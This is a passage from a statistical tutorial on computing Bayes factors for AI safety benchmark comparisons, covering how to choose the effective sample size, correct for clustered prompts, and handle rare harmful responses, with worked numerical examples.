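The centre of the prior is a bigger problem. Using the data twice did little harm in the running example, because BIC's prior was almost flat around zero. Here the prior is only 1.4 standard errors wide, so centring it on the observed differences builds much of the result into H1. It is also too narrow for the eJAB formula, which assumes that the prior is wide compared with the standard error. An exact calculation with the same prior gives a break-even value of 9.8, barely above chi-squared's average of 9 when H0 is true. Centring the prior on zero raises the break-even value to 14.8.

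A stated prior avoids these difficulties. Suppose that under H1 the true changes in the ten categories scatter around their average with a standard deviation of τ, and that SE is the standard error for one category. If the categories are equal in size and their change scores have similar scatter, the earlier formula for a bell-curve prior extends to

BF01 = (1 + τ²/SE²)^(q/2) × exp(−(Q/2) × τ²/(τ² + SE²))

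The break-even values for the 450-prompt example are as follows.

| Method | Break-even chi-squared | p value at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| BIC | 55 | 0.00000001 |
| eJAB | 12.4 | 0.19 |
| Stated prior, τ = 3 points | 11.0 | 0.28 |
| Stated prior, τ = 5 points | 13.5 | 0.14 |
| Stated prior, τ = 10 points | 20.1 | 0.017 |

At this size, eJAB gives a Bayes factor within the range produced by the stated priors, while BIC gives one far outside it. For a chi-squared of 16.9, the 5-point prior gives a BF10 of 2.7 and eJAB gives 3.0, both modest evidence that the change varied between categories. A developer who put the same F statistic into the BIC formula could report overwhelming evidence that the change did not vary.

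## Which sample size to put into the formula

Many benchmarks have several possible values of n. Suppose the developer in the running example wrote 40 harmful requests, rephrased each in ten ways to make 400 prompts, and sampled five responses to every prompt from each version. An analyst could count 40 families of prompts, 400 prompts or 2,000 responses per version. The table shows the BIC conversion for each choice if z stays at 2.13.

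| One observation is | n | BF01 | Standard deviation of the implied prior (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a prompt family | 40 | 0.65 | 9 |
| a prompt | 400 | 2.1 | 28 |
| a response | 2,000 | 4.6 | 63 |

The same z favours a change by 1.5 to 1 in the first row and no change by 4.6 to 1 in the last. The odds differ because BIC's prior has a standard deviation of √n standard errors (last column), so a larger n means a wider prior. *Model Selection in Linear Mixed Models* (2013) warns that an effective sample size results from a choice of prior, which is "arbitrary and is not intrinsic to the problem".

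Holding z fixed isolates the effect of n. In practice, related prompts and repeated responses also affect the standard error, and therefore z. The analyst has to correct the standard error before choosing n for the penalty.

### Correcting the standard error

Rephrased versions of one request tend to succeed or fail together. If retraining teaches a model to refuse one of ten phrasings, it will probably refuse some of the others too. Ten such prompts therefore carry less information than ten unrelated ones, and a standard error calculated as if they were independent is too small.

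The usual correction is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of observations in each cluster and ρ (rho) is the intra-cluster correlation, which is 0 if observations in the same cluster are no more alike than observations from different clusters, and 1 if they are identical. Clustering multiplies the standard error by the square root of the design effect. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry the same information.

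Kaur calculates that even a small correlation, ρ = 0.1, gives a design effect of 1.9 with ten prompts per family and 3.4 with 25. In a comparison of two versions, ρ should be the correlation between change scores. If both versions fail on every phrasing of a request, their harmful responses are highly correlated, but every change score is zero.

Suppose ρ is 0.1 for the change scores in the running example. The standard error rises from 1.41 to 1.94 points, z falls from 2.13 to 1.55, and the effective sample size is 400/1.9, or 211.

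| What the analyst corrects | z | n | BF01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.13 | 400 | 2.1 |
| n only | 2.13 | 211 | 1.5 |
| Standard error only | 1.55 | 400 | 6.1 |
| Both | 1.55 | 211 | 4.4 |

The two corrections have opposite effects on the Bayes factor. A larger standard error lowers z, making the 3-point improvement easier to explain by chance, while a smaller n reduces the penalty on H1. An analyst who lowers n but leaves z unchanged makes the evidence for an improvement look stronger, although clustering should make it weaker.

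If the two versions have identical scores, z is zero and BF01 depends only on n. A design effect of 1.9 then lowers BF01 from 20 to 14.5, so a developer who ignores clustering overstates the evidence for no change.

Repeated responses to one prompt also form a cluster, and they are often strongly correlated. Suppose the developer collects 2,000 responses from each version, five per prompt, pairs them, and finds the same rates of 8% and 5%, with the same share of discordant pairs as before. Treating the pairs as independent gives a z of 4.8 and a BF10 of about 1,900. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 3, the effective sample size is 667, z is 2.75 and BF10 is only 1.7. If ρ is 1, the four extra responses per prompt add no information, and BF01 is 2.1 again.

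A developer with the raw data can avoid estimating ρ by averaging the five responses to each prompt and running a paired t test on the 400 average changes. If the prompts come in families, the developer can average over each family instead.

### Choosing n for the penalty

Even without clustering, the rules for n differ. Aust and colleagues define the effective sample size by writing the standard error as σ/√n, where σ doesn't depend on the amount of data. For a paired test, n is the number of pairs. For two separate samples, it is

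n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂)

which is 200 if each version answers its own 400 prompts. Faulkenberry's F formula for independent groups counts all 800 responses. With the unpaired z of 1.72 from the running example's percentages, BF01 is 3.2 by the first rule and 6.4 by the second.

Statistical programs and textbooks differ on which sample size to use in BIC for clustered data. Cho, Wu and Naveiras (2022), in *The Effective Sample Size in Bayesian Information Criterion*, report that SPSS, Mplus and the R package lme4 use the total number of observations, while the MIXED procedure in SAS uses the number of clusters. *Bayesian Information Criterion for Linear Mixed-effects Models* (2021) reports the same split between nlme, which counts observations, and Monolix and saemix, which count subjects.

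With 400 prompts and five responses per prompt from each of two versions, lme4 would count 4,000 observations, while SAS would count 400 prompts. For the same data and the same pair of models, the BF01 calculated from lme4's BIC values would be √10, or about 3.2, times the BF01 calculated from SAS's.

Cho and colleagues derive a penalty for two-level data, such as students within schools or responses within prompts. The right n in their derivation depends on how quickly information about a parameter accumulates. If the change between versions is the same on every prompt, each response helps estimate it, so the penalty uses the total number of responses. If the change varies between prompts, extra responses to the same prompts eventually stop helping, because a different set of prompts could still have given a different average. The penalty then uses the number of prompts.

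Retraining rarely affects every prompt equally, and in the running example most prompts didn't change at all. This is a reason to use the number of prompts as the sample size rather than the number of responses. If the change also varies between families, the same reasoning supports counting the 40 families instead.

However, Cho and colleagues note that this large-sample rule assumes the real variation between clusters is much larger than the noise in each cluster's average. With ten prompts per family and a ρ of 0.1, the two are about equal, so 40 is only a rough guide.

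Richard Jones proposed an information-equivalent n in 2011. For observations that share a cluster-level effect, the formula in *Model Selection in Linear Mixed Models* reduces to the number of observations divided by the design effect, which gives the 211 calculated above. With the corrected standard error, BF01 is 4.4 at n = 211 and 1.9 at n = 40.

The corresponding priors have standard deviations of 28 points (the scatter of single prompts) and 12 points (the scatter of family averages). Both calculations are valid, but 12 points is closer to how much scores usually change between successive releases.

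A prior stated in percentage points avoids the second correction, because the formula for a bell-curve prior uses only z, the standard error and τ. With τ at 3 points, correcting the standard error for a ρ of 0.1 raises the running example's BF01 from 0.37 to 0.79, which still favours a change, but barely. Aust and colleagues also suggest working directly with the standard error when the effective sample size is hard to determine.

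### The repeated-measures formula

Psychologists often test each participant under several conditions. A benchmark has the same structure if every version answers every prompt, with prompts as the participants and versions as the conditions. Faulkenberry's *Estimating Bayes factors from minimal summary statistics* adapts the BIC conversion to this design.

With n prompts and k versions there are nk scores, but Faulkenberry counts only n(k − 1) independent observations. Once a prompt's average score is known, only k − 1 of its scores can still vary freely. The formula is

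BF01 ≈ √[(n(k − 1))^(k−1) × (1 + F/(n − 1))^(−n(k−1))]

For two versions, n(k − 1) equals n, so the formula becomes the earlier one for a paired t test, and the running example's F of 4.54 again gives a Bayes factor of 2.1. If a third version also answered the 400 prompts, n(k − 1) would be 800.

Faulkenberry's worked example comes from an experiment in which 23 people picked the digit printed in the larger font. The researchers expected the earliest point at which responses begin to be the same whether or not the digit in the larger font was also the larger number. F(1, 22) was 1.336 (p = 0.26), which gives a BF01 of 2.4.

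Nathoo and Masson had proposed a more complex method that estimates the correlation between a participant's scores. It uses an effective sample size of

nk/(1 + ρ(k − 1))

which runs from nk if the scores are unrelated down to n if they are perfectly correlated. It gives 2.5 for the same experiment. For the running example, where the four-way table of outcomes supplies the necessary sums of squares, it counts about 600 effective observations and raises BF01 from 2.1 to 2.5.

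Faulkenberry compared the two methods on simulated experiments with three conditions, 20 to 80 participants, and either weak or strong correlation between a participant's scores. The methods favoured the same hypothesis in at least 93% of the data sets in every setting. But when there was a small real effect and the correlation was weak, both wrongly favoured H0 in more than 90% of data sets. The wide prior caused more errors than the choice between the two sample sizes.

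The simulated participants were independent of one another, so the study does not cover families of similar prompts. If prompts are related, F itself is too large and needs correcting before it goes into the formula. *Computing analytic Bayes factors from summary statistics in repeated-measures designs* (2022) replaces the BIC approximation with an exact calculation from F and its degrees of freedom, but this calculation also needs the corrected F.

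### How closely related benchmark prompts are

Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, measured how much prompts cluster. They converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated a statistic that is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and close to 1 for tight clusters. The three parts of HarmBench scored between 0.61 and 0.66. Four sets of attacks from Garak, a tool for testing the security of language models, scored between 0.73 and 0.88.

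Similar wording doesn't guarantee similar results, so they also fitted a hierarchical model to responses from two small language models on four Garak tests. The model groups prompts by meaning and assumes all prompts in a group have the same success rate. Its predictions for held-out prompts had errors 4% to 73% smaller than those of simpler methods, which suggests the groups reflect real differences in behaviour. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

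If those factors were design effects for the running example, the effective sample size would be between 71 and 308. After both corrections, BF01 would be 3.1 with the smallest factor and 5.6 with the largest.

These figures are a rough guide. Llewellyn and colleagues count each group as a single independent sample, which overstates the loss in effective sample size if prompts within a group behave differently. They also studied the success rates of individual models, and changes between two versions may be less correlated. HarmBench, where they measured only the wording, had some of the weakest clustering in their comparison.

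### What recent evaluations count

Some researchers repeat the whole test and count each run as one observation. In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) optimised the safety instruction given to Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, using a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. One optimised instruction reduced compliance with the harmful requests by 3.86 points (95% interval 0.99 to 6.73).

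They got this interval by sampling five responses to every request, calculating the overall change for each of the five runs, and applying a t test to the results. With four degrees of freedom, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors either side, rather than the usual 1.96. The standard error is therefore 2.87/2.78, or 1.03 points, and t is 3.7. Putting n = 5 into the BIC formula gives a BF10 of 19. That is too high even for this narrow comparison, because the p value is 0.020, for which the Sellke bound is 4.7.

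Dherin and colleagues used five runs to account for randomness in the responses and the grading, and the interval reflects that randomness. But all five runs use the same 100 requests, so their spread doesn't measure how much the result would vary with other requests. More runs would narrow the interval without adding information about that variation.

A net change of 3.86 points is roughly four of the 100 requests switching from harmful to harmless responses. If four switched and nothing else changed, a t test across requests would give a t of 2.0 and, with an n of 100, a BF01 of 1.3, slightly in favour of no change. The true Bayes factor depends on how the improvement was spread over the requests, which can't be worked out from the average.

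Counting prompts can also leave very few observations. Suppose a developer samples 240 responses to each of ten prompts and analyses the ten averages. This analysis accounts for the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, but BF01 can't exceed √10, or 3.2, however similar the two versions are. Counting all 2,400 responses would raise the maximum to 49, even though the developer tested no new prompts.

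In 2023, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew harmful responses from Claude 2. Each prompt was run five times, so the sample size could be 328 prompts or 1,640 responses. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. The rate per response is closer to what users experience, but the number of harmful responses is missing. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, there were between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.2% to 1.2% of all responses.

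The card also reports that in one of the four cases, about half of the sampled responses had the problem. That is far above the average rate, so responses to the same prompt were clearly correlated. In a comparison with a later model, setting n to 1,640 instead of 328 would multiply BF01 by 2.2 at the same z, although with so few failures the number of discordant pairs would matter more.

Human testers who adapt their attacks raise a similar problem. If an expert sends a hundred messages and bases each on the model's last reply, Kaur counts one trial, because the messages are neither independent nor drawn from the same distribution. A second trial would have to start over with a different tester or random seed and no information from the first. In Kaur's reporting template, developers state the trial unit, the number of responses per prompt, ρ and the effective sample size.

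### When only the summary is available

Few developers publish those details, so a reader usually has to work with a range of sample sizes. The simplest approach is to compute the Bayes factor at the smallest and largest defensible n and report both. BF01 is proportional to √n when z is fixed, so the second Bayes factor is the first multiplied by the square root of the ratio of the larger n to the smaller.

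The smallest defensible n is usually the number of separate sources of prompts, such as templates, scenarios or original requests before rephrasing. The largest is usually the number of distinct prompts, if both versions answered all of them. The number of responses is defensible only if responses to the same prompt are no more alike than responses to different prompts, which is rarely plausible.

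The range is wide for *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, in which Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) asked models whether they would endorse 779 statements about topics such as seeking power and escaping human oversight, spread evenly over 13 categories. As a control, they gave a model extra training on a generic set of safety principles and found no significant effect on its risky endorsements. Even if the endorsement rate had not changed at all, BF01 would be only 3.6 with categories as the unit, compared with 28 with statements. Counting categories is the stricter choice, and it makes sense for a claim about risky dispositions in general.

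If the published standard error treats related prompts as independent, the reader should also try a plausible design effect. In the running example, which has 40 families, the uncorrected z gives a BF01 between 0.65 and 2.1. With a ρ of 0.1, the corrected z gives a BF01 of 1.9 if n is the 40 families and 4.4 if n is the effective sample size of 211. A reader who knows only that the 400 prompts came from 40 requests should therefore report a BF01 of 0.65 to 4.4 and leave open whether the new version is safer.

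## When harmful responses are rare

The conversions so far treat the observed difference between two versions as normally distributed. This works well when each version fails on dozens of prompts, but some models now give only a handful of harmful responses on a benchmark, or none. Suppose the old version fails on 3 of 520 prompts (the size of AdvBench) and the new version on none. One standard method then favours no change by 32.5 to 1, while another favours an improvement by 2 to 1.

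### What goes wrong near zero

A harmful-response rate can't be negative, but the usual 95% interval can include negative values because it assumes a normal distribution. For 3 failures in 520 prompts, the interval runs from −0.1% to 1.2%. For no failures, the standard error is √(0 × 1/520) = 0, so the interval has zero width, as if the benchmark had shown that the model never fails.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows both faults in practice on a tool-use benchmark of 20 questions. In the paper's simulations of thousands of small benchmarks with known true scores, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions.

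When an analyst compares two versions, a version with no harmful responses adds nothing to the standard error of the difference. In the 3-against-0 example, the whole standard error of 0.33 points comes from the old version. If neither version gives a harmful response, the difference and its standard error are both zero, so there is no z statistic. A common rule of thumb is to use the bell curve approximation only when n × s × (1 − s) exceeds 10, where s is the true rate. For rare failures, this means the expected number of failures should be more than about ten, which takes about 10,000 prompts at a rate of 0.1%.

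Switching to the odds ratio creates a different problem. The odds of a harmful response are the harmful responses divided by the harmless ones, and the odds ratio compares the two versions' odds. Analysts usually work with its logarithm, whose standard error is

SE = √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

where a and b are the two versions' harmful counts and c and d their harmless counts. If one count is zero, both the log odds ratio and its standard error are infinite. Aust and colleagues note that JAB is undefined if the prior has zero height at the estimate, and a bell curve's height falls to zero at infinity.

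The BIC conversion can mislead even before the count reaches zero. *On the Hauck-Donner Effect in Wald Tests* (Yee, 2020) analyses cases where the Wald statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) shrinks as the estimate moves further from H0. Suppose the old version fails on 20 of 520 prompts. If the new version fails on 2, the Wald z for the log odds ratio is 3.14. If it fails on only 1, z drops to 2.95, because the 1/b term doubles from ½ to 1 and the standard error grows faster than the estimate. With n = 1,040 responses, the BIC conversion then lowers BF10 from 4.3 to 2.4, although the new version failed less often.

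Yee shows that the likelihood-ratio test doesn't have this fault. It compares the probability of the data under the best-fitting separate rates with their probability under the best-fitting shared rate, so it needs no standard error. When this test is used in the BIC formula, BF10 rises from about 190 to about 1,400 as the new version's failures fall from 2 to 1. Yee proves that in a two-by-two table of counts, the reversal can occur only if the log odds ratio is at least 2, meaning the odds differ by a factor of more than seven. Safety comparisons can reach that ratio when one version has almost no failures.

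Using the likelihood ratio only partly corrects BIC when harmful responses are rare. The BIC approximation is derived for a likelihood that peaks inside the range of possible rates, where its slope is zero. If a model gives no harmful responses to 520 prompts, the likelihood of a harmful-response rate s is (1 − s)^520, which peaks at the edge of the range, s = 0, and falls steeply from there. If every rate is equally plausible beforehand, the average likelihood is exactly 1/521. The penalty for a free parameter is therefore about n, the number of prompts, instead of BIC's usual √n.

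### Three failures against none

The table gives six Bayes factors for the 3-against-0 result. The first three use the BIC conversion with n = 1,040, the total number of responses. The sixth also applies if both versions answered the same prompts.

| Method | p value | BF01 |
|---|---|---|
| BIC, likelihood ratio | 0.041 | 4.0 |
| BIC, Wald statistic for the difference | 0.082 | 7.1 |
| BIC, Fisher's exact p value | 0.25 | 17 |
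| Independent uniform priors on the two rates | – | 32.5 |
| Bell-curve prior on the log odds ratio | – | 1.15 |
| Uniform prior on the split of discordant pairs | – | 0.5 |

The BIC rows share a penalty of √1,040, or 32, but differ in their measure of how well H0 fits. If the versions are equally safe, each harmful response is about as likely to come from one as from the other, so all three would come from the old version about one time in eight. The best-fitting separate rates make the data about eight times as probable as a shared rate does, so BF01 is 32 ÷ 8 = 4. The Wald statistic uses a normal approximation, which puts this ratio at only 4.5. With hundreds of harmful responses, the two methods would nearly agree.

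Fisher's exact test holds the total number of harmful responses at three and calculates how often they would split this unevenly by chance. A 3–0 split in either direction, the most uneven possible, has a probability of about 2 × (1/2)³, or 0.25. An analyst who converts Fisher's p value therefore can't get a BF01 below 17 from three harmful responses, however they are divided between the two versions. Bowyer and colleagues cite a 1969 result by Patricia Altham that explains why the test is conservative. The test's one-sided p value matches a Bayesian calculation whose prior favours the opposite conclusion. Here, that prior is equivalent to adding one imaginary harmful response to the new version's record and one imaginary harmless response to the old version's.

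All three BIC results use the unit-information prior, which has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, although the two versions together failed on just 0.3% of prompts. If the analyst instead uses the effective sample size that Aust and colleagues recommend for two separate samples, which is 260 here, the Bayes factors halve to 2.0, 3.6 and 8.3, but the prior's standard deviation is still over five points.

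Independent uniform priors are worse still. Under H1, each version's harmful rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, and the old version's results have no bearing on the new version's rate. The new version therefore has a 1/521 probability of zero failures, the same as for 200 failures or 520. Under H0, the versions share a rate, and the old version's three failures suggest that it is low, which raises the probability of zero failures to 6.2%. Dividing 6.2% by 1/521 gives a Bayes factor of 32.5 in favor of H0. It is this large because H1 puts half its prior probability on the new version failing on most prompts, even though the old version rarely failed.

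The same uniform priors cause far less trouble in estimation. If we assume the rates differ, these priors give a 94% probability that the new version has the lower rate. Bowyer and colleagues recommend uniform priors for intervals on small benchmarks, and their simulations support this, including when two models answer the same questions. But the simulations tested intervals, so they don't justify a Bayes factor of 32.5 for "no change".

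### An exact Bayes factor for discordant pairs

If both versions answered the same prompts, an exact Bayes factor needs only the discordant pairs. Suppose the new version fixed b of the old version's failures and newly failed on c prompts. Call the long-run share of changes that are fixes θ (theta). Under H0, fixes and new failures are equally likely, so θ is ½ and the probability of exactly b fixes is

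C(b + c, b) ÷ 2^(b + c)

where C(b + c, b) is the number of orders in which the fixes and new failures could occur. Under H1 with a uniform prior, every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. As in the earlier example of a grader that picks the safer of two answers, this makes every possible number of fixes equally probable:

∫ C(b + c, b) × θ^b × (1 − θ)^c dθ = 1/(b + c + 1)

Dividing the first result by the second gives

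BF01 = (b + c + 1) × C(b + c, b) ÷ 2^(b + c)

For three fixes and no new failures, this gives 4 × 1 ÷ 8, or 0.5, so BF10 is 2. A reader can calculate this from the two percentages and the number of prompts when one version never fails, because the two versions then can't have failed on the same prompt.

In the running example, with 22 fixes and 10 new failures, BF01 is 33 × 64,512,240 ÷ 2³², or 0.50. The exact calculation favours a change by 2.0 to 1, whereas BIC favours no change by 2.1 to 1. They disagree because their priors differ, not because harmful responses are rare, since 32 discordant pairs are enough for a fair approximation. With 8% of prompts discordant, the true change can't exceed 8 points in either direction, and the uniform prior on θ spreads H1 evenly over that range. Its standard deviation is 4.6 points, against 28 for BIC's prior. The earlier bell-curve prior, with a standard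 deviation of 5 points, gave almost the same BF01, 0.45.

For larger numbers of discordant pairs, the exact formula is close to

BF01 ≈ 0.8 × √(b + c) × exp(−z²/2)

where z is McNemar's statistic. BIC has √n in place of 0.8 × √(b + c), so adding prompts that neither version fails on raises BIC's support for no change but leaves the exact result alone. The next table shows how much this matters when the new version fixes a few failures and introduces none, on a benchmark of 400 prompts.

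| Fixes, with no new failures | Exact McNemar p | Exact BF01 | BIC's BF01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.37 |

With no changes, the exact Bayes factor is 1, so the data favour neither hypothesis. The BIC value of 20 comes from setting z to zero, although z is 0/0 and therefore undefined. One fix also gives exactly 1, since a single change had to go one way or the other. After six fixes, the exact formula favours a change by 9 to 1, while BIC has only just reached neutral.

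*EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports several results of this size. It tests software that blocks an AI agent's unsafe actions, so it compares defences on one model, but the arithmetic is the same as for two model versions. Each combination of model and domain has 35 direct attacks and 35 indirect ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 working with files, the paper's defence cut successful direct attacks from two (5.7%) to none (BF10 = 1.3) and indirect attacks from five (14.3%) to none (BF10 = 5.3). On another benchmark, no attack on GLM-5.2 succeeded with or without the defence, which shows only that this model already resisted those attacks.

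If the extremism set in OpenAI's May 2026 card for GPT-5.5 Instant does contain 53 prompts, unsafe answers rose from none to three. The formula then gives a BF10 of 2, which is weak evidence of a deterioration, although the card describes the result as "comparable". BIC would instead favour no change, with a BF01 of 1.6.

### Objections to the uniform prior on the split

Consonni and La Rocca (2007), in *Intrinsic tests for the equality of two correlated proportions*, explain why the hundreds of prompts on which both versions behaved the same drop out of the Bayes factor. They split the problem into three unknowns: how often the two outcomes differ, which way they differ when they do, and how the unchanged cases divide between the two possible outcomes. Only the direction distinguishes H0 from H1, so the contributions of the other two unknowns cancel if the analyst gives them the same independent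 priors under both hypotheses.

The authors acknowledge that some statisticians disagree and think the total sample size should count. For safety benchmarks, the unchanged prompts contain useful information. If only 3 of 520 prompts changed, the average harmful rate on prompts like these can't have moved far, and a developer could reasonably report that as a limit on the size of the change. But this limit gives little evidence about whether a rare harm became rarer or more common, which may be what matters.

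Consonni and La Rocca worry instead that a uniform prior may unduly favour H0, because it gives as much weight to a version that only ever fixes failures as to one that fixes slightly more failures than it introduces. They propose a family of priors that concentrate around an even split. To build one, the analyst imagines some discordant pairs that split as fair coin tosses would, updates the uniform prior on each possible result, and averages over the results. Imagining more pairs makes the prior narrower.

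They illustrate this with made-up surveys of voters before and after a speech, assuming even prior odds.

| Opinion changes | p value | Probability of H0, uniform prior | Range with narrower priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 one way, 10 the other | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.47–0.64 |
| 21 one way, 9 the other | 0.04 | 0.29 | about 0.24–0.29 |
| 7 one way, 1 the other | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.22–0.26 |

The narrower priors matter most in the top row, where the changes are fairly even. When seven changes go one way and one goes the other, they slightly weaken the evidence for a shift in opinion, because they give less weight to lopsided splits. The narrower priors make little difference to the safety examples. With up to three imaginary pairs, BF10 for three fixes and no new failures stays between 1.8 and 2.0. With 32 imaginary pairs, BF10 in the running example rises from 2.0 to about 2.6.

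A similar method works when the versions answered separate sets of prompts. *Bayesian sequential analysis of adverse events with binary data* (2025) applies it to side effects in medical trials, calculating a Bayes factor from the total number of side effects and the number that came from one treatment. If the two sets of prompts are equally large and failures are rare, harmful responses can be treated like discordant pairs. A uniform prior on their split again gives a BF10 of about 2 for three failures against none.

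### Priors on rates or on odds

Rare outcomes cause the same difficulty in medicine. *A Puzzle of Proportions* (Dablander, Huth and colleagues, 2021) compares two Bayesian tests on 39 null results from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the same collection that Aust and colleagues later used to check JAB. The more popular test puts independent priors, usually uniform, on the two rates. The other puts normal priors with a standard deviation of 1 on the log odds ratio and on the average of the two groups' log odds.

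In a trial comparing looser and tighter control of blood pressure in pregnancy, 15 of 493 women in one group and 13 of 488 in the other lost the pregnancy. The test with independent priors gives a BF01 of 12.3, while the log-odds test gives 1.17. Across the 39 results, the median BF01 is 12.3 with independent priors and 4.8 with the log-odds prior. Several comparisons of two vaccines against human papillomavirus gave Bayes factors of around 100 with independent priors but never more than 10 with the log-odds prior.

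To isolate the pattern, Dablander and colleagues calculated Bayes factors for two groups of 100 with identical results. The table adds two results with no harmful responses, each on 520 prompts.

| Result in both groups | BF01, independent uniform priors | BF01, log-odds prior |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| 0 of 100 | 50.75 | 1.4 |
| 0 of 520 | 261 | 1.5 |

As the shared rate approaches zero, support for H0 grows under independent uniform priors and nearly disappears under the other prior. Dablander and colleagues trace this to what H1 predicts for the second group given the first. If the first group's true rate is 50%, independent uniform priors give a 20% chance that the second is within 10 points of it. If the first rate is 0%, that chance falls to 10%, because the second rate can differ in only one direction. The expected difference under H1 is therefore largest at extreme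 rates, where large differences are least plausible.

A prior on the log odds ratio describes proportional changes in the odds. Doubling the odds raises a 2.5% rate by about 2.4 percentage points, but a 50% rate by about 17. When both groups have low rates, H1 therefore predicts only a small difference in percentage points, close to H0's prediction of none, and finding no harmful responses in either group hardly distinguishes the two hypotheses.

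The choice of prior can reverse a conclusion. In a large trial of aspirin, 26 of 11,034 people who took a placebo had a fatal heart attack, compared with 10 of 11,037 who took aspirin. Independent uniform priors give a BF01 of 19.78, which is strong evidence, on the scale that Dablander and colleagues use, that aspirin made no difference. The log-odds prior gives a BF10 of 5.36 in favour of a difference. BIC falls between the two, with a BF01 of about 4 if n is the total number of people in the trial. The coin-toss formula, applied to the 36 deaths, gives a BF10 of 7.3.

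Rates of 0.24% and 0.09% are plausible for serious harms from an AI model, and a fall from the first to the second, by more than half, would be a real improvement. A test that gives strong evidence of no change from such data is unsuitable for rare harms. Dablander and colleagues recommend the log-odds test as the default for comparing any two proportions, and the argument for it is strongest when failures are rare.

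They also warn that an ordinary sensitivity check can miss the problem. For the trials with rare outcomes, they tried a range of independent priors, including some that gave more weight to small differences, and still found substantial support for H0. They saw how much the result depended on the prior only when they switched to the log odds. A developer who reports that a result is "robust to the choice of prior" should say which kinds of prior it tried.

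The log-odds test's default settings aren't ideal for safety benchmarks either. The normal prior on the average log odds puts most of its weight on rates between 12% and 88%, and a rate of 0.3% is almost six standard deviations from its centre. For three failures against none, the default gives a BF01 of 1.15. Widening this prior enough to make very low rates plausible, while keeping the prior on the odds ratio, gives a BF10 of 1.5. Both values are close to neutral, but an analyst should shift or widen the prior on the average log odds when the old version's rate is known to be low.

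With that change, the log-odds test and the coin-toss formula are closely related. When failures are rare, the odds ratio is nearly the ratio of the two harmful rates. A uniform prior on the split gives a 50% chance that this ratio is between one third and three, while the bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 gives a 73% chance. If threefold changes between successive releases would be unusual, the bell curve is therefore the better choice for comparing them.

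### How much a clean result is worth

Developers often cite a clean result (no harmful responses) for the new version on its own. Kaur measures the strength of this evidence with a likelihood ratio between two fixed harm rates, one half the other. On 520 prompts, a model with a true rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of a clean result, and one with a rate of 0.05% has a 77% chance. A clean result therefore favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1 (0.77/0.59).

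A clean result is much more informative at higher rates. The table shows how strongly a clean result on 520 prompts favours the lower rate, and how many prompts are needed for three levels of evidence.

| Rates compared | Evidence from 520 clean prompts | Prompts for 2 to 1 | Prompts for 10 to 1 | Prompts for 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 13.7 to 1 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
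| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

A harm that is ten times rarer requires about ten times as many prompts. Kaur calculates that if a developer can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't reach even 2 to 1 for rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. These figures assume independent prompts, so clustering would make a clean result weaker evidence.

One harmful response can favour the higher or the lower of two rates, depending on which rates are compared. If a model gives one harmful response to 520 prompts, the result favours a rate of 0.1% over 0.05% by 1.54 to 1, because a model with the lower rate is less likely to give any. The same result favours 0.5% over 1% by almost 7 to 1, because a model with a 1% rate would give about five on average.

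Kaur also suggests a way to avoid needing enormous benchmarks. Suppose a team of expert attackers would succeed against a dangerous model 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team fails, that one campaign favours the acceptable model by 9 to 1. This is about as much evidence as 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses would provide for a harmful-response rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1%. The numbers are illustrative, and a developer would have to measure both success rates on reference models. If attackers succeed equally often against safe and dangerous models, their failure provides no evidence.

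These likelihood ratios are Bayes factors, but they compare two exact rates for one model, whereas the rest of this discussion compares two versions. A developer therefore can't quote 13.7 to 1 as evidence that a new version is safer than the old one, or that it is unchanged.

The approach can, however, extend to two versions. Suppose H1 is that the new version's failure rate is exactly half the old version's, with a uniform prior on the old rate under both hypotheses. Three failures from the old version and none from the new then favour H1 by about 3.2 to 1. With independent uniform priors, the same data favoured no change by 32.5 to 1. The results differ because this H1 makes a realistic prediction.

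### Detecting a halving of a 1% rate

Comparing two versions takes more data than checking one. With 400 prompts, Kaur's unpaired one-sided test rarely detects a fall in the harmful rate from 1% to 0.5%. It does little better with AdvBench's 520 prompts, detecting the fall 22.6% of the time, and with SafetyBench's 2,100 prompts it does so 59.3% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting the fall would take about 3,679 prompts per version.

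When power is low, the Bayes factor is likely to provide little evidence of a real halving in the failure rate. With 400 prompts, we would expect about four failures against two. The coin-toss formula then gives a BF01 of 1.6, which slightly favours no change. With 2,100 prompts, we would expect 21 failures against 10 or 11, which gives a BF10 between 1.0 and 1.5. Even with 3,679 prompts per version, the expected 37 failures against 18 give a BF10 of only about 4.5.

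## Bayes factors with a chosen prior, a direction or a tolerance

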